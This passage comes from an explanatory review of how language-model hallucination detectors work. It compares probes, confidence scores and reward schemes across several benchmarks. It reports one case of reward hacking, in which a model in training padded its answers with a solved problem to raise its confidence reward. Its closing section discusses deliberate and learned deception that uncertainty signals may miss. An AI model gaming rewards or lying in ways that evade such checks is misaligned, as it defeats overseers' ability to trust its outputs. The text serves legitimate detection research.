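| EigenScore (INSIDE) | No | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift | No | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Text-only baseline | No | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

On HaluBench, SAPLMA led MIND and HaloScope by 0.24. Both label-free methods scored 0.67, which is well above chance, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe them as near chance. The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, where asking the model whether an answer is true scored 0.68 and SAPLMA scored 0.75. Over all twelve models, SAPLMA averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT, and 0.71 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.54.

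### Who wrote the answers?

On HaluBench and RAGTruth, the twelve models that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested probably read answers that other models had written, although the two researchers describe the models as responding freely. They list a single set of labels for each dataset, with exactly 250 right and 250 wrong answers on HaluBench, but twelve models writing their own answers would have made different numbers of errors. RAGTruth's human labels also belong to answers by older models, such as Llama 2. And one of the 22 methods, which according to the paper works only on supplied answers, has a score of 0.97 on HaluBench.

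This puts some label-free methods at a disadvantage. EigenScore measures disagreement among the tested model's own samples, which reveals little about an answer from a different model. In a dataset with one right and one wrong answer to each question, a score that depends only on the question is the same for both answers, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. This may be why EigenScore's AUROC was 0.50 on four of the six datasets, though it reached 0.59 on TruthfulQA, which also pairs right and wrong answers.

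Pairing could also explain why activation variance pointed the wrong way on TruthfulQA. The method feeds the variances to a logistic regression. If the right answer to a question is in the training set, the wrong answer is in the test set, and both have nearly the same variance, the classifier will tend to call the wrong answer right. Confident myths are not a full explanation, because a classifier trained on labels from TruthfulQA should have learned that low variance means a myth.

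### Other problems with PARALLAX

The paper's text doesn't match its full results on RAGTruth. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the full results list 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM, another supervised probe. If the 0.78 is correct, RAGTruth is not the unsolved benchmark the paper describes. In other work, classifiers trained on lookback ratios also averaged about 0.8 across RAGTruth and a similar dataset. The near-chance results for probes may come from the small training set of 400 answers, or from having Llama 3.3 read other models' text.

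The text-only baseline has a similar discrepancy. The paper reports a score of about 0.50 on datasets without the answers in the prompt, but the baseline scores 0.77 on HaluBench. SAPLMA's lead over this baseline, which never runs the model, is therefore 0.14, not 0.41. The baseline's formula also uses the reference answer, which a detector in real use would not have, so its 0.98 on HaluEval doesn't prove that wording alone would reveal the false answers. DRIFT's fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is better evidence that the supplied texts made detection easy.

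Some of the label-free methods in PARALLAX are also simplified reimplementations. Its version of MIND gets pseudo-labels from output entropy instead of Wikipedia. Its version of HaloScope scores a hidden state by the error left after rebuilding it from a few main directions, whereas the original trains a classifier on its own guessed labels. Du and colleagues tuned the original HaloScope with some labels and tested it on the model's own answers. On TruthfulQA, it came within 0.02 of the same kind of detector trained on real labels. The PARALLAX version trailed SAPLMA by 0.24 on the same dataset, so the measured gap depends heavily on the setup.

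Finally, results for the same detector on the same dataset vary within the paper. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, a medical dataset, is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a later check. On HaluBench, it is 0.91 in the main results and 0.80 in the transfer test. Differences of less than 0.1 between methods are therefore hard to interpret, but SAPLMA's lead over the label-free methods on HaluBench is larger than that.

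### Why simple probes suffice

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* also found a large gap. It tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on right and wrong answers supplied by TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets. Among the supervised probes, a logistic regression on the best layer had a mean AUROC of 0.95, and SAPLMA had 0.92. The best training-free method, asking the model, had 0.66, followed by HaloScope at 0.61, EigenScore at 0.57 and CCS at 0.54. The scores from *LLM-Check* had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on every dataset, the result a constant score would give, so that implementation may not have worked. Answer length alone had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61, too low to explain the probes' results.

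To see what the probes use, the study computed the average hidden state of the wrong answers, $\mu_1$, and of the right ones, $\mu_0$. The difference between them defines a direction:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Scoring each answer by its position along δ gave an AUROC of 0.83, so this one direction contains most of the usable information, but finding it requires labels. δ accounts for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states, which helps explain why label-free methods fall short. HaloScope, for example, looks for the directions in which answers vary most, and most of this variation is unrelated to whether they are true.

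Logistic regression does better than δ alone because it can also cancel noise. Suppose right and wrong answers differ by 1 on average in one coordinate and not at all in a second, and both coordinates have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. If the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.8, subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first raises the AUROC to 0.88, because the second coordinate, though useless by itself, predicts part of the noise in the first. In the study, a linear method that corrects for such correlations reached 0.92, which closed 73% of the gap between δ and logistic regression.

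Removing δ from the hidden states lowered the AUROC to 0.50. This was almost guaranteed, because the removal gives the two groups the same average and leaves a linear classifier nothing to separate them by. The result is therefore weak evidence for the study's conclusion that the direction is necessary for detection. Comparing logistic regression with a neural network gives better evidence that the signal is simple. The neural network could have used other differences between the groups, but the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.002.

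The choice of layer also matters less for trained probes than for many label-free scores. Always using the middle layer gave 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the best layer in each case. Averaging the predictions from five good layers added only 0.002.

### Which token to read

SAPLMA uses the last token, which works for a short statement but may be a poor choice for a long answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Know More than They Show* that information about truth is concentrated in specific tokens, and that using them significantly improves error detection.

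To choose which tokens to probe, Orgad and colleagues give the question and the long answer to a separate algorithm, which can be a language model, to extract the short exact answer. They check that it appears word for word in the long answer, then consider its first and last tokens and the tokens just before and after it. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies on the coast", the probe would use "is", "Sydney" and the comma instead of the final word. This step needs no correctness labels, so a label-free score could use it too.

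Probes applied to the question before the model answers are direct alternatives to EigenScore and semantic entropy. All three depend more on the question than on the particular answer, but the probes don't need ten sampled answers.

One kind of probe needs no correctness labels. It learns to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state, so multiple answers are sampled only to collect training data. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these probes generalised better than probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. In PARALLAX, such a probe scored 0.67 on HaluBench, the same as MIND and HaloScope.

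### When the labels come from another dataset

A detector trained on labels should be most vulnerable on new kinds of data, and several studies confirm this. Orgad and colleagues found that their error detectors failed to generalise across datasets, and concluded that models represent truthfulness in several ways. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found the same failure in probes that check answers against a supplied text. It suggests that each probe may learn quirks of its training task, or that there may be no signal common to all the tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested SAPLMA on altered versions of statements and attributed the probes' success to superficial resemblance.

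*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found that the directions for different datasets were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12. The directions for two halves of TruthfulQA, split by subject, had a similarity of 0.85. The paper takes this contrast as a sign that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But both halves of TruthfulQA share a format and a source, so a direction that reflected only how people wrote the false answers would also be similar in both.

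A probe trained on supplied answers can fail on the model's own answers even when the questions are the same. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the study's probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on supplied answers, but the direction learned from them had an AUROC of only 0.48 on answers the model had written.

In PARALLAX, the supervised probe DRIFT had an AUROC on HaluBench of 0.73 when trained on HaluEval, 0.59 when trained on TruthfulQA, and between 0.31 and 0.35 when trained on any of the other three datasets. The label-free methods MIND and HaloScope both reached 0.67, beating four of the five transferred probes. A plain average of head entropy also did better on question answering than a hidden-state probe trained on other datasets.

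The best evidence against label-free methods on new data comes from uncertainty heads. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced these small networks, which are separate from the language model and have about 10 million parameters. An uncertainty head estimates whether each claim in a text is false. Its inputs for each token are the probabilities of the most likely tokens and the weights that every attention head gives to a few preceding tokens.

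Shelmanov and colleagues trained the network on biographies written by Mistral 7B, using GPT-4o to label the claims, and tested it on biographies and seven other topics, such as cities, films and historical events. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which for random guessing equals the share of claims that are false. The best label-free method was Claim Conditioned Probability, which uses token probabilities.

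| Method | Biographies | Average of seven other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Claim Conditioned Probability | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The uncertainty head's lead over the best label-free method was 0.16 on biographies and 0.17 on the other topics, so it didn't shrink. But these topics are close to the training data, because in every case the same model wrote a text about something well known and GPT-4o graded it. The test shows that a detector can work on a new topic, as SAPLMA did on held-out topics, but not that it can work on a new task.

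The choice of features also seems to affect transfer. Uncertainty heads that used attention weights and token probabilities scored 0.64 on held-out biographies, and adding hidden states lowered the score to 0.59. Shelmanov and colleagues think hidden states contain so much information about the subject that the network overfits. In another test, they trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and applied them to Chinese ones. SAPLMA scored 0.33, lower than average output entropy at 0.44, while the uncertainty head scored 0.54.

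### How many labels does a probe need?

On data like its training data, a probe can overtake label-free methods with few labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best results on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers. On HaluBench, the best probe did about as well with 20 labels as with 400. DRIFT's input there has 49,164 numbers, so the fact that 20 examples were enough suggests that right and wrong answers differ in some obvious way. The text-only baseline scored 0.77, so wording may be one such difference.

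The best type of probe also depends on the number of labels. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, a method that first reduces the hidden state to three directions did better than ordinary logistic regression when both had up to 200 labels, but logistic regression did better with 500 or more.

Adapting an existing probe may not save much work. The same study trained probes on one dataset and adapted them to another with 500 labelled answers. On Mistral-7B, the adapted probes averaged an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on the new dataset. Probes adapted to HaluEval's dialogues scored about 0.74, while simply asking the study's three models averaged 0.81.

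The cost of labels varies with the task. Shelmanov and colleagues spent about $100 using GPT-4o to mark one model's answers to 3,300 biography prompts. At that price, a label-free method has little advantage for checking well-known facts, especially since its user would still need some labels to set a threshold. It has a greater advantage when no person or stronger model can reliably mark the answers.

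### Do internal signals beat token probabilities?

Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so it is worth asking whether better use of token probabilities would do as well. *Lowest Span Confidence* proposes a training-free score, LSC, that looks for the two neighbouring words about which the model was least sure. It averages the token probabilities within each word to get $q_k$, then computes

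$$\text{LSC} = -\log \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

If the words of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.50, the weakest pair is "is Sydney", with an average of 0.70. LSC is 0.36, and adding more high-probability words to the end doesn't change it. Averaging over two words also makes the score less sensitive to a single rare but correct word.

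The paper compared LSC with methods that sample six extra answers. These are AUROCs when an answer counts as right if a text-comparison model rates it at least 0.9 similar to a reference:

| Score | Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B, CoQA | Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| EigenScore | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
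| LSC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

LSC beats EigenScore in all four cases, although it needs only one answer and no hidden states. Part of its lead on CoQA may come from grading that penalises long answers. Long answers have more word pairs, so their weakest pair tends to be weaker. The very low scores for perplexity on CoQA fit this explanation, since extra, easily predicted words would make a long answer look confident.

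LSC did much worse on human labels, with an AUROC of 0.59 on RAGTruth and 0.60 on FELM, a collection of open-ended answers with marked errors. Perplexity scored 0.47 on RAGTruth, and two scores that use the probabilities of all possible next tokens reached 0.63 and 0.65 on FELM.

The comparison has no supervised probe, but PARALLAX gives some idea of how much labels and hidden states each contribute. On HaluBench, mean log-probability alone scored 0.56. A logistic regression trained on several statistics of the token probabilities, including their minimum and variance, scored 0.76, and SAPLMA scored 0.91. Labels made token probabilities much more useful, and hidden states added another 0.15. However, the text-only baseline scored 0.77, so the logistic regression may partly have learned to recognise how the wrong answers were worded.

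Token probabilities also fail when the model is sure of its mistake. LSC ranked the false claim that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War among the riskiest 0.1% of comparable answers. But when a model was asked how to bake hard-boiled eggs and invented an oven temperature and baking time, LSC ranked the answer among the safest 1%.

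## Do the signals track being right or being sure?

The signals mostly track being sure. A label-free signal depends only on what happens inside the model, so it can detect an error only if the model processes that error differently from a correct answer. Many errors come with low confidence, which is why the signals often work. But models also make confident mistakes. On one well-studied group of these, token probability does no better than guessing, and detectors trained on labels do only somewhat better.

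### What a signal can't detect

Correctness depends on the world, so an internal signal can track it only as far as the model's processing happens to differ between right and wrong answers. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow, a model asked for the capital would still answer "Canberra", with the same attention weights, hidden states and token probabilities as today. Every internal signal would give that answer the same score as before, although it would now be wrong.

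Call an answer settled if the model gives it high probability, repeats it when asked again, and shows none of the other usual signs of hesitation. Here are 100 imaginary answers, checked by a detector that flags the unsettled ones:

| | Settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 accepted | 10 flagged (false alarms) |
| Wrong | 8 accepted (missed errors) | 22 flagged |

The detector catches 22 of the 30 errors, but 12% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the eight settled errors look like the 60 settled right answers. Popular myths are the same kind of error as those eight, and activation variance had an AUROC of only 0.27 on TruthfulQA, although the way the test paired its answers may also have contributed to that low score.

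Looking for unusual hidden states has the same problem. Agnimo and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state lies from a reference collection. It was among the five worst signals in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They suggest this is because the same model produces both right and wrong answers, so the hidden states behind wrong answers need not be unusual.

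### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that ignorance couldn't explain. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with random sampling. They then asked the same questions after a short preamble. In one preamble, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, two students prepare for a test. The preambles made the model get some of these questions wrong.

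One study measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the second most likely one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, it used labels to find the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, 10% to 40% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold. The study counted only errors that a preamble caused on questions the model could answer, so these percentages don't give the share among all errors.

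Any imperfect measure will put some errors on the wrong side of the threshold, so these rates alone don't show that confident errors are a distinct group. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under both preambles. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either preamble did so under both. Randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 4%. This suggests that confident errors depend partly on the question, not just on chance.

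Neither instruction tuning nor a larger model solved the problem. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors with the child's preamble had a probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was as confident in its errors as the 9B model, or slightly more so.

### Errors that resemble recall

A model can also be confident because it has learned a strong but misleading association. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may write that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where he lived before becoming president.

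In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated such errors from plain guesses. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. For each answer, they blocked attention from the last token to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors, such as a guess at an obscure person's birthplace.

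The table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers, measured by AUROC:

| Detector | Trained on labels | Llama, associated | Llama, other | Mistral, associated | Mistral, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | No | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | No | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Attention to the subject | Yes | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
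| Last token's hidden state | Yes | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

An overall AUROC would hide this difference. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors, so token probability would score about 0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.49, or 0.80, on all errors together. Associated errors made up about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and about 1% on the least popular. Confident errors may therefore be more common in everyday use than in a test full of obscure questions.

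The way Cheang and colleagues chose the associated errors probably makes the contrast look sharper. They picked errors that depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, then compared them with all correct answers, including those that depended on it only weakly. The experiment shows that token probability fails to detect a sizeable group of errors, but not that errors fall naturally into two groups.

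Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse to answer instead of making errors. When they trained it on the other errors, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to errors of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. Training it on associated errors instead raised the 28% only to 33%. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that when a model has learned something false, the resulting error can be both confident and consistent, so the most direct way to detect it is to compare the answer with outside evidence.

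### Is there a truth signal apart from confidence?

There is some evidence that hidden states contain information beyond the model's confidence. On Llama's associated errors, the probe on the last token's hidden state scored 0.69, while token probability scored 0.49. But the probe may have learned which types of fact the model tends to get wrong, rather than whether a given answer is true, because Cheang and colleagues used a fixed sentence template for each type.

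Steering, which changes hidden states while the model writes in order to influence the answer, provides another kind of evidence. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that steering reduced errors by as much as 22% on facts the model had otherwise answered correctly, but by less than 8% on facts it had consistently got wrong. They argue that steering can succeed only where the model has stored the right answer. They also trained probes specifically on confident errors about known facts, and these probes outperformed existing methods at preventing such errors by 1% to 5%.

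Supervised probes can find information that predicts truth, but most tests don't hold confidence constant, so they don't clearly separate the two. Contrast-Consistent Search doesn't rely on the model's own answers, but it may pick up some other feature instead of truth.

A clearer experiment would pair each wrong answer with a right one matched on probability, consistency across samples, length and question type. A signal that measures only confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these pairs, while a truth signal would score higher. The experiment should also change the model's confidence without changing its answers, which should leave a truth signal unchanged.

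### How models set their confidence

Research on entropy neurons shows that the second part of this experiment is possible. Before a model turns its last hidden state into a score for every possible token, it rescales the hidden state to a standard size. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed how entropy neurons, a group of last-layer neurons that earlier researchers had discovered, affect confidence through this rescaling. They add to a part of the hidden state that has almost no direct effect on the token scores. This makes the hidden state larger, so the rescaling shrinks the part that does affect the scores.

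Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 1, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length √3 at right angles to it. The total length doubles to 2, so rescaling halves the token scores. If two tokens had scores of 4 and 2, their scores become 2 and 1, and their probabilities change from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. The same token is still the most likely, but the entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.58.

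To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activity at its average, once with the rescaling free to respond and once with it held constant. Holding the rescaling constant removed much of the effect of entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters from several families. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, holding one such neuron at its usual level lowered the output entropy by up to 70% on repeated text, where the model can predict the next token by copying. The neuron seems to work as a hedge. It slightly raises the training loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

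Later work supports the mechanism but shows that it explains only part of a model's confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) disabled three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In versions of the model without the rescaling step, disabling the same neurons had almost no effect on the loss. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The neurons therefore can't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence.

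Other experiments examine how models compute and use confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered models' hidden states and measured how often they declined to answer. Changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in the rule for when to decline accounted for 26%. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied the confidence that models state in words. Interventions after the answer affected the stated confidence, but interventions while the model was producing the answer did not. The paper concludes that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If so, stated confidence is more than a copy of token probability, but it could still be high for a false answer that seems to fit, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace.

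### Which signals have passed a causal test?

A signal can be a useful sign of correctness without causing it. Fever is a good sign of infection, but lowering the patient's temperature doesn't cure the infection.

Researchers have tested output entropy more directly than the other signals. Entropy neurons change it but rarely change which token is most likely, so a model that always picks the most likely token gives nearly the same answers. Entropy can therefore change without any change in correctness. Blocking attention to the subject changes the model's output, but in Cheang and colleagues' experiments, blocking it affected associated errors much as it affected correct answers. Clipping extreme hidden-state values, as Chen and colleagues did for EigenScore, also changes a model's answers but does not always improve them.

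The evidence for lookback ratios, head entropy, RAUQ and Chain-of-Embedding seems to be only correlational. Researchers have compared these scores with labels and used some of them to choose among texts, but they have not, for example, changed a head's attention spread to see whether the answers improve. Xu and colleagues changed the reasoning process, and their method increased both accuracy and the share of low-confidence steps. But the method also changed how the model represented each step, so the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to lower confidence alone.

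### What happens when confidence becomes the goal

Reinforcement learning has a model write several answers and makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards the model's confidence instead, so it needs no solutions. For an answer of L tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, the reward is

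$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{L\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(v)\big)$$

This is the average divergence of the output probabilities from an even spread. With a vocabulary of four tokens, an even spread scores 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08.

The first results were encouraging. Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training on correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct answers lowered it to 8.5%. Self-certainty also separated right from wrong answers better in the model trained with Intuitor than in the one trained on correct answers, so it was still informative after becoming the training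 goal, at least in these runs.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models using self-certainty and two entropy measures as rewards. Most base models improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes below their starting accuracy, though Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Instruction-tuned models gained little. The early gains came mainly from better instruction following, and reasoning improved only slightly.

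Zhao and colleagues had found that such training can fail when an unchanging copy of the original model supplies the confidence scores. The model in training learned to add an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its reward, but its accuracy collapsed at around step 100. They avoided this by computing the reward from the current model, and concluded that doing so prevents such exploitation. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, challenge that conclusion. They tuned five rewards based on confidence or agreement, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

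Their explanation is that these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. The simplest case is a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. If the majority answer has probability p, training moves it towards

$$p^{*} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 3 and training reaches the target each time, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.82, then 0.93, then 0.98. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney".

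He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model surer of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In another test, the highest-reward answers to the training problems were mostly wrong, but training on them still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. An improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the reward measures correctness.

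Training fails in different ways depending on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found both problems in programming tasks. Between steps 10 and 100, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while answers from a model trained with an ordinary reward averaged about 5,300. Self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, but problem-solving did not improve. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gains last by comparing certainty across tokens and answers and using the result only selectively. It reports better results than earlier methods, but its rewards still come entirely from the model's own probabilities.

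A signal that works on an ordinary model may therefore stop working once training rewards it. Anyone using a signal to check answers should keep it out of the reward, or test it again with fresh labels after training. Using it to choose among finished answers is safer, because that doesn't change the model. Running the code a model writes also avoids the problem, because the result doesn't depend on how confident the model is.

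### Honest mistakes and deliberate falsehood

None of these results shows that the signals can detect a deliberate lie. When a model makes an honest mistake, its output may be uncertain because it lacks the relevant knowledge. If it has stored Canberra as Australia's capital but deliberately answers "Sydney", that source of uncertainty is absent, and the output may be as confident and consistent as a true answer. A lie might leave other traces, such as a conflict between the stored answer and the stated one, but a signal tuned to uncertainty wouldn't necessarily detect them.

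The terms in this field can obscure this difference. Azaria and Mitchell's paper has "lying" in its title, but it didn't test deliberate lies. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues use "dishonest" for answers that contradict what the model knows, without requiring an intention to deceive. They also avoided manipulative prompts.

A proper test would start with facts that the model reliably states when asked directly. Researchers would then give the model a reason to state something false, and compare the resulting false answers with true answers and honest mistakes of equal confidence. The easiest way would be to tell the model to lie, but a model following that instruction may process a falsehood differently from one that learned to deceive because its training rewarded deception. A detector that works on instructed lies would still need testing on learned deception.
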